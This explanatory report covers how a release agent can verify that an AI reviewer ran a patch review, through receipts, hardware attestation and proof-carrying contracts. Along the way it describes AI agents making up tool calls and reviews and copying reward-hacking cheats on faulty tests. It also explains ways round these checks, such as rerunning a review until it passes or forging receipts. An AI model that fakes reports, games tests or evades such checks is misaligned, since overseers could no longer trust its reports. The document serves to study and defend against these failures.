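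The theorem's proof also shows only that two models produce the same type of output. The second model could still catch many of the first one's mistakes, but its agreement is weaker evidence if the two make the same mistakes.

Sorting tools by type can also mislabel claims. A database query counts as an observer, but the database may contain a note that a model wrote. A release agent that looks up `safety_reviewed: true` has observed only the field's value, which doesn't establish that a review took place. The label therefore has to depend on the claim and its origin rather than on the tool that returned it.

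### When three approvals count as one

Suppose the release agent requires three reviews of each patch. If the reviews are independent, the chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 patches, all 900 sound ones pass and, on average, 0.8 of the 100 flawed ones pass too, so about 0.09% of the patches that pass are flawed.

Suppose the second and third reviewers copy the first one's verdict. Twenty flawed patches then pass all three reviews and make up 2.2% of the approved patches, the same as with a single review. The release agent sees three approvals whether the reviewers copy or work independently. With copying, it pays $6 per patch for the protection of one $2 review and accepts about 24 times the risk it expects.

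Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without any contact. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of effectively independent votes for k judges:

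effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By this measure, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel beat its best member on only one dataset, by 0.2 percentage points.

If two patch reviewers' misses had the same correlation, both would miss a flaw with probability 0.2² + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. The second review would still help, but much less than if the misses were independent: 1.1% of passed patches would be flawed, compared with 0.4%. Kohli's tasks were not safety reviews, so a caller would have to measure the correlation on its own patches.

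Ma and colleagues list the same problem among 13 risks for companies that use several agents. In "false corroboration from shared provenance", procurement, product and finance each approve a proposal after consulting the same dashboard, and the file records three independent confirmations. In the related "verification vacuum", a contract passes between departments, each points to another for the required check, and the contract is signed without it. Ma and colleagues define both risks but do not test either.

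One experiment tested whether a claimant's standing affects a review. A reporter wrongly blamed a software vendor for an incident. Reviewers publicly repeated this false explanation in 1.7% of runs when the reporter was an intern, and in 20% when the reporter was a vice president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer records when the claim came from the vice president. If several reviewers answer to the same executive, they may reach the same wrong verdict even without seeing each other's work.

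### Reviewers who share a memory

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), hiding the first agent's answer from the reviewing agent and phrasing the question differently did not make the review independent, because both agents read from the same memory store.

The store, Graphiti, held an outdated rule that allowed a harmful action, such as deploying software after a single review, and a current rule that forbade it. Graphiti had marked the outdated rule as revoked but still returned it in ordinary searches, and the agents received its text without the mark. In each run, an executor chose an action and recorded its decision in the store. A reviewer then answered a separate question about what the rules required. The same model played both roles.

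| Condition | Executor chose the unsafe action | Reviewer then chose it too |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 354 of 810 runs | 341 of 354 (96.3%) |
| Shared store, executor's decision not recorded | 360 of 810 runs | 294 of 360 (81.7%) |
| Revoked rules filtered from every read | 0 of 810 runs | no cases |

The reviewer caught the executor's error in fewer than 4% of cases. Using the same model for both roles probably contributed, since models differed greatly in how often they followed the old rule. But no agent chose the unsafe action when the filter removed that rule, so the error depended on the shared record. The executor's recorded decision then made the reviewer more likely to agree.

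A revoked rule can also keep influencing agents through recorded decisions that were based on it. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues stored the decisions of executors that had followed the revoked rule as explicit records. Because Graphiti treated these records as current information, the filter removed the old rule but not the decisions based on it, and later agents chose the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. Graphiti's ordinary process for adding information kept only 22 of 358 such decisions as current records, but 19 of those 22 led the next agent to the unsafe action.

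The same could happen to a patch review. If an agent stores "Patch 12 is safe to release" based on a review that someone later withdraws, marking only the review as revoked leaves the conclusion in place. The store needs a link from each conclusion to the records that support it, so that withdrawing a record also withdraws the conclusions based on it.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

An agent can learn from a shared record both what is supposedly true and what it can get away with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

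When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled that code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An "accepted" label did not mean that anyone had approved the method, but agents often cited it in their written reasoning as permission to copy the cheat.

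The label explains only part of the copying. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, and 74 of 84 did so after Vaid removed the labels. The agents could also see a working method in the record, which no honest solution could offer. This may be why rejecting a cheat gave limited protection when its code stayed visible. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code also cheated.

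Corrections worked best before a cheat was accepted. When an honest teammate warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled as accepted in the record. Adding a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating did not carry over to a second problem in the same networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, for most of them. Every problem was also impossible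 to pass honestly, which is not true of most real work.

Vaid did not test safety reviews, but the release agent's log could have a similar effect. If the log shows that the release agent accepted "passed" reports from reviewers that opened no files, a reviewing agent that reads it learns that it can do the same and that this seems to be allowed. The operator can reduce this risk by hiding earlier reports from each reviewer until it has submitted its own. This also stops reviewers from copying each other's verdicts, but they can still make the same mistakes.

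## What evidence can show that a check was run?

The release agent needs evidence the reviewing agent could have produced only by running the review. Each kind of evidence replaces trust in the reviewing agent with trust in something else, such as the company that runs the review tool or a chip maker.

| Evidence | What the caller has to trust | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | The agent | That the agent made the claim |
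| A log the agent writes | The agent, and anyone who can edit the log | What the agent recorded at the time |
| A receipt | The system that runs the tool | That the tool ran, on which input and with which output |
| A hardware attestation | The chip maker and often the cloud operator | That a particular program ran, even if the operator is dishonest |
| Re-execution | The caller's own machine | What the correct result is |
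| A machine-checked proof | A small checker and the definitions in the proved statement | That the statement follows from those definitions |

### The agent's word and its own log

A caller can easily get an agent to say that it ran a check, but an agent that can invent a user's approval can also invent a review. A log adds details that the caller can compare with other records, but the agent can invent those details too. A tamper-evident log would reveal later changes, but not an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

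A separate program can keep the log instead. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes one, called safeagents, which checks an agent's tool calls and writes the blocked ones to a local file. The program protects the agent's owner from the agent, but it doesn't help anyone who deals with that owner, because the owner can switch it off and outsiders can't verify the file.

### Receipts from the system that runs the tool

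The program that runs an agent's tools has direct evidence of whether a call took place. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses this in a system called NabaOS. Its receipts rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. The system works in six steps:

1. The user makes a request, such as finding Alice's emails.
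2. The program runs the email search and creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, key facts such as the sender, and the time. It signs the receipt with a secret key.
3. The program gives the model the search results and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as direct tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source, and so on, with the identifier of the supporting receipt.
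5. A verification program looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares it with the claim. If the model claims that the search found nothing, the receipt must show zero results.
6. The user receives the answer with a trust level for each claim or paragraph, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu tested this on simulated answers in four languages, 1,200 with a planted error (200 of each type) and 600 without one.

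| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checks added about 12 milliseconds per answer and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers caught 45% of the errors, wrongly flagged 12% of the clean answers and took several seconds. Basu gives NabaOS's overall detection rate as 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. An invented call has no receipt, so in principle the system should catch every one, but it missed 5.8%. Errors made by real agents may also be subtler than planted ones.

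Some of the checks depend on the model labelling its inferences and tool output correctly. Models followed the labelling instructions in 85% to 92% of cases, and a dishonest model could label every inference as tool output. Other checks can detect invented tool calls and wrong counts without the labels. However, a faulty tool still gets a valid receipt for its wrong output.

The signature covers the identifier, the tool's name, the hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the key facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. The verifier can avoid this problem by recomputing both from the tool's output, which the output hash protects. NabaOS also uses the same secret key to create and check signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. A host that issues receipts to other companies therefore needs a public-key signature, which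 it creates with a private key and anyone can check with the public key.

### A receipt for the patch review

For the patch example, the host of the review tool could issue this receipt, with a signature that covers all the other fields:

```
{
  "receipt_id": "r-20417",
  "request_id": "release-881",
  "tool": "patch_review",
  "reviewer_version": "sha256:91c3...",
  "patch_hash": "sha256:7be0...",
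  "files_reviewed": 10,
  "files_in_patch": 10,
  "patch_executed": false,
  "verdict": "passed",
  "finished_at": "2026-12-04T10:32:07Z",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

Before installing a patch, the release agent's program checks the signature, computes the patch's hash and compares it with the one in the receipt. It takes the verdict from the receipt and ignores the reviewing agent's own summary. This exposes all five kinds of false report described earlier:

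| What the reviewing agent did | What the release agent finds |
|---|---|
| Ran no review | No valid receipt for this patch |
| Reviewed six of the ten files | `files_reviewed` is 6 |
| Reviewed an earlier version | `patch_hash` does not match |
| Found a flaw but reported "passed" | `verdict` is "flaw_found" |
| Claimed "verified end-to-end" without running the patch | `patch_executed` is false |

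The host has to fill in these fields from its own records. Even then, `files_reviewed` can only count the files the host passed to the reviewing model. It can't show how carefully the model examined them.

A reviewing agent could also repeat a review until the patch passes. If a review misses a flaw 20% of the time and the misses are independent, a flawed patch has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three reviews. The agent could attach only a favourable receipt, which would be genuine. The release agent should therefore ask the host for every receipt with that patch's hash.

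If the reviewing agent's operator also runs the host, the operator holds the signing key and can issue receipts for reviews that never ran. The receipts then protect the caller from the model's mistakes and fabrications, but not from an operator who skips reviews to save $2 on each.

### Attestations in software supply chains

Software companies already use signed records when one party makes a program and another checks it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records. Google introduced it in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it, according to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*. It addresses a problem much like the outdated review, since a company may scan a program for flaws and then release a version that was changed after the scan.

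SLSA's main record is provenance, which describes where, when and how someone produced a piece of software. Build systems commonly write it in the in-toto format. An in-toto statement identifies its subject by hash and contains a typed claim about it, for example that a particular build platform made this file from a particular version of the source code. A review could use the same format, with the patch as the subject and the verdict as the claim.

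The signature's reliability as evidence depends on who can access the signing key. SLSA's build levels run from 1 to 3. *Verified Builds*, a guide for developers, says that moving from level 1 to level 2 takes almost no extra work on a hosted service. Level 3 requires separate, temporary build environments and signing keys that the build steps can't access, which takes considerable work for a company that runs its own build server. This separation is essential for agents, because an agent that can run commands where the signing key is accessible could sign its own approval.

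SLSA recommends trusting a few platforms and automatically verifying everything they produce. People then have to examine only the platforms by hand, however many patches pass through them. But a compromised platform can harm everyone who relies on it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders took over the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. Higher SLSA levels make such an attack harder.

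SLSA does not cover whether developers wrote secure code or whether the producer is malicious. A company can use it to require that two people review every change, but a signed record of two approvals does not show how closely either person looked.

### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the machine's owner. When a program loads there, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a protected key. A remote caller can then check which program is running without trusting the operator's word.

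Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this to prove that a service ran a particular safety filter. The filter's code is public, while the developer's agent stays private. For a user's message x and the response r, the hardware signs two values:

m = hash of the program that contains the filter

d = Hash(x, r)

The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the published program, and compares d with the hash of the message and response. If all three checks succeed, the published program produced that response to that message. In tests, the checks detected changed filter code in all 10 attempts, a changed attestation in all 100 attempts, and a changed response in all 100 attempts.

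The protected environment made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Creating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because the environment needs more memory.

In these experiments, outside companies ran the language models, including the one that judged whether content was safe. The attestation therefore covered the program that sent text to that model and acted on its verdict, but not the model itself. A caller would still have to trust the company running the model, or require the model to run inside a protected environment too.

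In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety evaluations on a small model inside a trusted execution environment. A developer may not want to share its model, and an auditor may not want to reveal its test questions, so each loads its material in encrypted form. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement that links hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions to the score. A public log stores the statement. When someone later uses the model, a new attestation can confirm that it is the same model that received that score.

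The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary processor, because the technology it used did not support graphics chips. This was slow and expensive:

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no protection | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, no protection | 202 | $0.12 |

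At these prices, the attested evaluation cost about 48 times as much as one on a graphics chip. Protection roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from using an ordinary processor. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of using the processor without protection.

Newer hardware removes much of this overhead. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of protected graphics chips at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Schnabl and colleagues noted that the protection did not yet work across several graphics chips, which large models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between the chips. In *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting a processor and a graphics chip together took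 about 1.2 seconds. This delay matters little for a service that attests once when it starts, but it is significant for one that starts a new environment for every short review. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) advises measuring the overhead in the actual system, since it depends on the workload.

Evidence that adds little overhead may still not fit the purpose. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that results for graphics chips mostly concern keeping data confidential and don't yet show that an agent's tool calls are genuine or recent. For the release agent, the attested program would have to include the request's number and the patch's hash in the data the hardware signs. Otherwise the reviewing agent could reuse an old attestation.

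The caller also has to trust the chip maker, the firmware and the service that checks attestations. According to the survey, manufacturers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks to gain speed, so someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds an organisation's endorsement to the manufacturer's signature. The endorsement adds about 5 milliseconds to the check and helps only if the caller trusts that organisation.

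The measurement also describes the program only at launch, and an attacker may take it over later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore attests agents again while they run. Checking once a second used about 0.04% of the verifier's processor time, and total overhead stayed below 5% in 14 of 16 configurations.

Regulators might eventually use the same technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that hardware could verify that a developer ran a specific safety evaluation and got a specific result, but says more research is needed before governments could rely on it.

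### Running the check again

A caller that repeats a check itself needs to trust only its own machine and software. This works well when the same input always gives the same result, as with a search for passwords in a patch. Repeating the check doesn't prove that the provider ran it, since the provider may have guessed the result. For a check like this, that matters only for payment, because the caller now has the result.

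Basu uses re-execution when another company's agent has done the work and no receipts are available. The system opens every web page the agent cites and repeats its calculations, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Web pages can change or block the request, which partly explains why invented sources had the lowest detection rate in the table above.

Rerunning a language model's review produces a second opinion rather than a test of the first. A zero-knowledge proof is another way to confirm the original computation. The provider publishes hashes of the model and the input, then produces a proof that this model gives this output. The caller can check the proof without running the model or seeing its weights, and neither side has to trust a chip maker.

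The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. Of the two systems Basu cites, zkAgent needs minutes per query, and zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running the model, a one-minute review would take almost 17 hours to prove. Even then, the proof would show only that the model produced the verdict "passed". That verdict could still be wrong even though the model ran correctly.

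### Proof-carrying code

A proof can also be about the result itself. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula considers a computer that must decide whether a stranger's program is safe to run. He requires the program's author to supply a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. A signature would only identify the author, and even trusted authors make mistakes.

The recipient publishes the rules, such as which parts of memory a program may read. Both sides then compute a logical statement, called the verification condition, from the rules and the program. If this statement is true, the program obeys the rules. The program's author has to find a proof of the statement, which can be hard. The recipient only has to check each step of the proof, and a basic checker takes a couple of pages of code. After one successful check, the recipient can run the program any number of times without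 further safety tests.

If someone alters the program or the proof, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the rules. Necula tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages inside an operating system. Handwritten filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a standard system that interpreted each filter and checked its memory use as it ran.

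The recipient still has to trust the checker and the rules. Necula expected proofs for realistic programs to be hard to produce and suggested that compilers generate them. Language models have since become much better at writing formal proofs, which makes it more practical for agents to supply them.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's division of labour to an agent's tool calls. The agent must attach a proof to each call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent works in an isolated environment and can affect what the contract protects only through the Airlock.

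A contract describes the relevant facts as a state s, such as the money committed so far and the hotels booked. It has these main parts:

- C(s) is true if the state obeys the contract's clauses.
- View(s) is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- A set of tools, each with a model D(i, s, s′), which is true if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′.
- A control routine, which only the Airlock can run. It starts the contract, keeps it within its clauses between calls, and ends it when necessary.

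Suppose the agent sees the view v and wants to call a tool with input i. It must prove two statements about every active state s that matches v and obeys C:

1. D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one state s′.
2. C(s′) is true for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) is true.

The second statement means that the call can't break the contract, whatever the outcome and whatever the agent can't see. It covers states during the call as well as at the end, whereas Meyer's invariant may be false while a routine runs. The first statement rules out the case where the model allows no outcome at all. In that case the second statement would be true only because there were no outcomes to violate it, and the agent could make a call that the model does not cover.

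The state may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof also has to cover a chosen number of control steps between the view and the call. If too many steps pass, the proof expires and the agent has to submit a new one.

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
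- It may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. A language model with a fixed prompt serves as the expert that rates hotels. The agency's agent then tries several calls:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected, because it has no recorded rating |
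| Ask the expert to rate the Belvedere | The rating is 5 |
| Ask again | The recorded rating of 5 again |
| Ask the expert to rate Hotel Aurora | The rating is 8 |
| Book the Aurora for one night, at no more than 900 euros | Accepted |
| Send the passport to an address in a fraudulent email | Rejected, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the fee before the consulate grants the visa | Rejected, because the goal is not yet true |
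| Collect the fee after all the bookings and the visa | Accepted, and the Airlock pays 300 euros |

The agent has committed no money when it books the Aurora. Whether the booking succeeds, fails or remains pending, the total stays at or below 900 euros and the hotel's rating is 8, so a proof exists. If the agent then tried to book another hotel for up to 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100 and no proof would exist. The Airlock rejects both calls because the agent can't prove the required statements, so it doesn't have to recognise the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as an attack.

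The contract also protects the agency. Once its agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa is granted, the Airlock pays without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the money.

Trace monitoring, as in ContrAgent, relies on rules that a program can decide immediately. The Airlock only checks proofs, so its clauses can include statements that no program could decide in general. The agent can also choose any strategy, as long as it can justify each call. However, a safe call does not run if the agent can't find its proof in time.

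### What the Lean proofs guarantee and what they assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from when the contract starts until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of calls and proofs. The agency receives the fee only if the goal is true when payment starts. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. The researchers wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean 4, a language whose checker verifies each step.

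These guarantees hold regardless of the agent's honesty or skill, provided that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock works as specified, and the agent has no other way to act. The parties can use hardware attestation to confirm which Airlock software is running, so even a contract with a machine-checked proof relies partly on the chip maker.

The parties must place the most trust in the tool models, because a proof about the booking tool covers only the outcomes in its model. If a hotel can add a fee that the model omits, the family may pay more than 2,000 euros even if every proof is correct. The parties must also interpret the records correctly. A recorded confirmation may show that the hotel once confirmed a room, but not that it still holds the room.

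Ciliberto and colleagues divide this work into reusable modules, such as one for payments, each with its own model, proofs and assumptions. The payment module requires the Airlock to record every instruction before sending it, and the payment company to respect the spending limit. The first condition can be proved from the code, but the second needs a commitment from the company and evidence that it keeps to the limit.

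The clauses may also fail to express what the parties want. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause by booking an unusable trip. The researchers suggest that other agents could search for such cases before anyone signs. They have not yet measured how well this works, how often agents find the required proofs in time, or what resources it takes to write a contract. The current version covers only one acting agent, and they leave subcontracts to a later paper.

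### A check that ran and a check that was adequate

Such a contract could require the release agent to prove, before it installs a patch, that a verdict of "passed" is recorded for that patch's exact hash. If the tool models are right, the agent could never install an unreviewed patch, even if an attacker controlled the agent. But the review itself would be an expert's judgement, like the hotel rating, and 2.2% of the installed patches would still be flawed.

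That share depends on how good the review is, and evidence that the review ran does not measure that. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe content. A patch reviewer that caught 54% of flaws and raised no false alarms would pass 946 of 1,000 patches, of which 46, or 4.9%, would be flawed. A program that always printed "passed" would pass all 1,000, of which 100, or 10%, would be flawed. All three reviewers could produce equally valid receipts and attestations. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

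Publishing the reviewer's code so that callers can verify its hash also helps attackers, who can test a flawed patch in private and keep changing it until it passes. If each version had an independent 20% chance of passing, this would take five attempts on average. Requiring the host to disclose every receipt would not reveal the failed attempts, because the attacker would run them on its own computer.

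Evidence of execution still helps the caller judge quality, because it lets the caller apply test results to later reviews. Suppose the caller plants 100 flaws and one version of the reviewer finds 80 of them. If the receipts for later patches contain the same version hash, the caller knows that the version it tested also reviewed those patches. It can then expect the reviewer to have found about 80% of their flaws, provided the patches and flaws are similar to those in the test.

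Some clauses have no planted answer to test against. Experts may disagree about whether a remaining risk is acceptable, as families may about whether a hotel suits them. For such clauses, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties choose an expert in advance, whose verdict counts as true under the contract. They recommend first testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, since a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. If the expert still gives a bad hotel an 8, the agent can prove that it may book that hotel, and the Airlock will accept the proof.

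## Who should be trusted to check, and who answers for a false report?

A receipt records which reviewer examined a patch, but the release agent's operator still has to choose that reviewer. Past experience is little help in choosing, because an operator can buy hundreds of reviews without learning which were any good.

### Why good reviews are hard to buy

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), using the removal of an appendix as an example. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. A safety review is similar because nine out of ten patches have no flaw, so a customer whose reviewer does nothing will find nothing wrong with most of them.

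Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car on sale is worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

The same could happen to reviewers. In the patch example, a genuine review costs $2 and prevents $8 of losses on average. Suppose half of all reviewers do the work, and customers who can't tell them apart pay the average value, $4. A genuine reviewer keeps $2, while one that skips the work keeps all $4. The price falls as more reviewers skip the work, and once fewer than a quarter do it, the price is below $2 and genuine reviewers lose money on every patch.

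### Agents that advertise their own abilities

Mittal argues that callers in networks of AI agents can see what an agent claims but not how often it succeeds. An unreliable agent can therefore freely copy a reliable agent's claims word for word. In Mittal's model, callers then have to treat all agents as average, and no provider gains by investing in reliability. This can happen even if nobody lies, because language models are poor at assessing their own abilities.

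Mittal's remedy is a "Trust Layer" on top of MCP and A2A. Besides the published success rates described earlier, it has two parts:

- Screening means testing an agent before relying on it. The caller can send tasks whose answers it already knows, or use the results of an outside assessor.
- Reputation is a record of how past work turned out.

An assessor could be corrupt too. Mittal therefore wants assessors to publish their tests so that others can repeat them, and to put down a deposit, which they lose if they inflate a result. Callers can also compare an assessor's predictions with their own experience. Mittal concedes that a provider and an assessor could still profit from colluding until callers notice.

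For this to work, keeping up a false claim must cost more than the claim earns. Suppose customers pay a trusted reviewer $3 more per patch than an untrusted one. Passing the screening and keeping a good record must cost an impostor more than $3 per patch, but a genuine reviewer less than $1, because $2 of the premium pays for the review itself. In Mittal's simulation, the share of providers making false claims falls from a majority to almost none once a false claim costs more than it earns, but this result follows from the model's assumptions.

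The model also treats each agent as either reliable or not. This leaves out the failure that matters most here, where a reviewing agent may be able to review a patch but still skip the work. Such an agent would pass any test of ability, so catching it requires checks on its real work, such as random audits.

### Comparing an agent's card with its behaviour

Under A2A, the provider writes its own card, which describes how to request a skill. As Mittal points out, the card has no field for how often the skill works, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. A program that always writes "passed" can therefore publish the same card as a careful reviewer.

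Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether agents behave as their cards declare. It reads the card and generates three kinds of request. For an agent that reports current weather, these might be:

- a request within its declared skill, such as the weather in Paris
- a request far outside it, such as scheduling a meeting
- a near miss, such as how much snow fell in Boston last winter

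A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it follows the agent's card. If the agent's tool calls are visible, AgentTrust compares them with the reply. For example, it checks whether an agent that politely refused a request had already used a tool that its card doesn't cover. One such call reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero.

Another pattern, "parametric override", most resembles a review that never ran. An agent asked for the weather in Tokyo describes the city's general climate without calling its weather tool. AgentTrust detects the skipped call because the agent called the tool for similar requests, and gives the reply a score of zero.

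A reviewing agent that skips its review tool on some test patches would show the same pattern. But AgentTrust defines normal behaviour by the agent's own tool calls, so an agent that never calls the tool would not deviate from its norm. A further check looks for tools that don't match any declared skill, but it doesn't check whether each declared skill has a matching tool. AgentTrust also excludes tool errors from its scores because they reflect the tool rather than the agent, so it might miss an agent that reports "passed" after its review tool crashes.

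These gaps look easy to close, for instance by requiring at least one call to the review tool for every "passed". Checking another company's agent is harder because it may not reveal its tool calls. AgentTrust can then score only the agent's text, which is the same whether or not the review ran. Red Hat also warns that the scoring model may share weaknesses with the agents it judges, and gives no figures for how many violations AgentTrust catches.

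### Ratings on a public ledger

A caller could instead rely on other callers' experience. ERC-8004, a standard launched on Ethereum in January 2026, provides three public registries for this, one for agents' identities, one for ratings, and one for independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry for independent checks, which would be the most useful for safety reviews, was not yet running on any of these blockchains.

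| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
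| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and almost no rating came with evidence that the rater had ever used the agent. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account.

The scores are also easy to change. The registry's summary is a plain average, and a single rating can be anywhere from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, and one new rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one extra top rating would lift the typical agent's average above 90. Under the standard, callers should choose whose ratings to count rather than rely on unfiltered averages, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems meant to help them choose don't exist yet.

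They flagged raters as coordinated if the first money in their accounts came from the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since customers of the same currency exchange could also have one. But many of the linked accounts also went through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or task, replacing the average with a more robust measure such as the median, and limiting the influence of accounts that share a funder. These changes would make ratings harder to fake. But even a reviewing agent's real customers can't tell whether it did the review, so they would mostly be rating its speed and politeness.

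Flaws that surface later are better evidence of whether a reviewer did the work. Over several hundred patches, customers could identify a reviewer that skips the work by its higher share of flawed patches, if they discover the flaws and trace them to the right reviewer. A provider can still improve its record by accepting only easy tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues note. It might also buy a good record, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer.

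### The auditors of Gujarat

A reviewer's honesty may depend less on its record than on who chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with human auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat, India, requires many polluting factories to commission environmental audits. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

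The two-year trial covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. They sent a second team to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy in these repeat measurements.

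Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The trial made all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

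The same conflict arises if the coding agent's operator picks the reviewing agent, since a reviewer that rejects too many patches may lose the work. A marketplace could remove the conflict by assigning reviewers at random and paying them from a fee on all developers. Repeat checks are easier for software in one way, because the second reviewer gets the same patch, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

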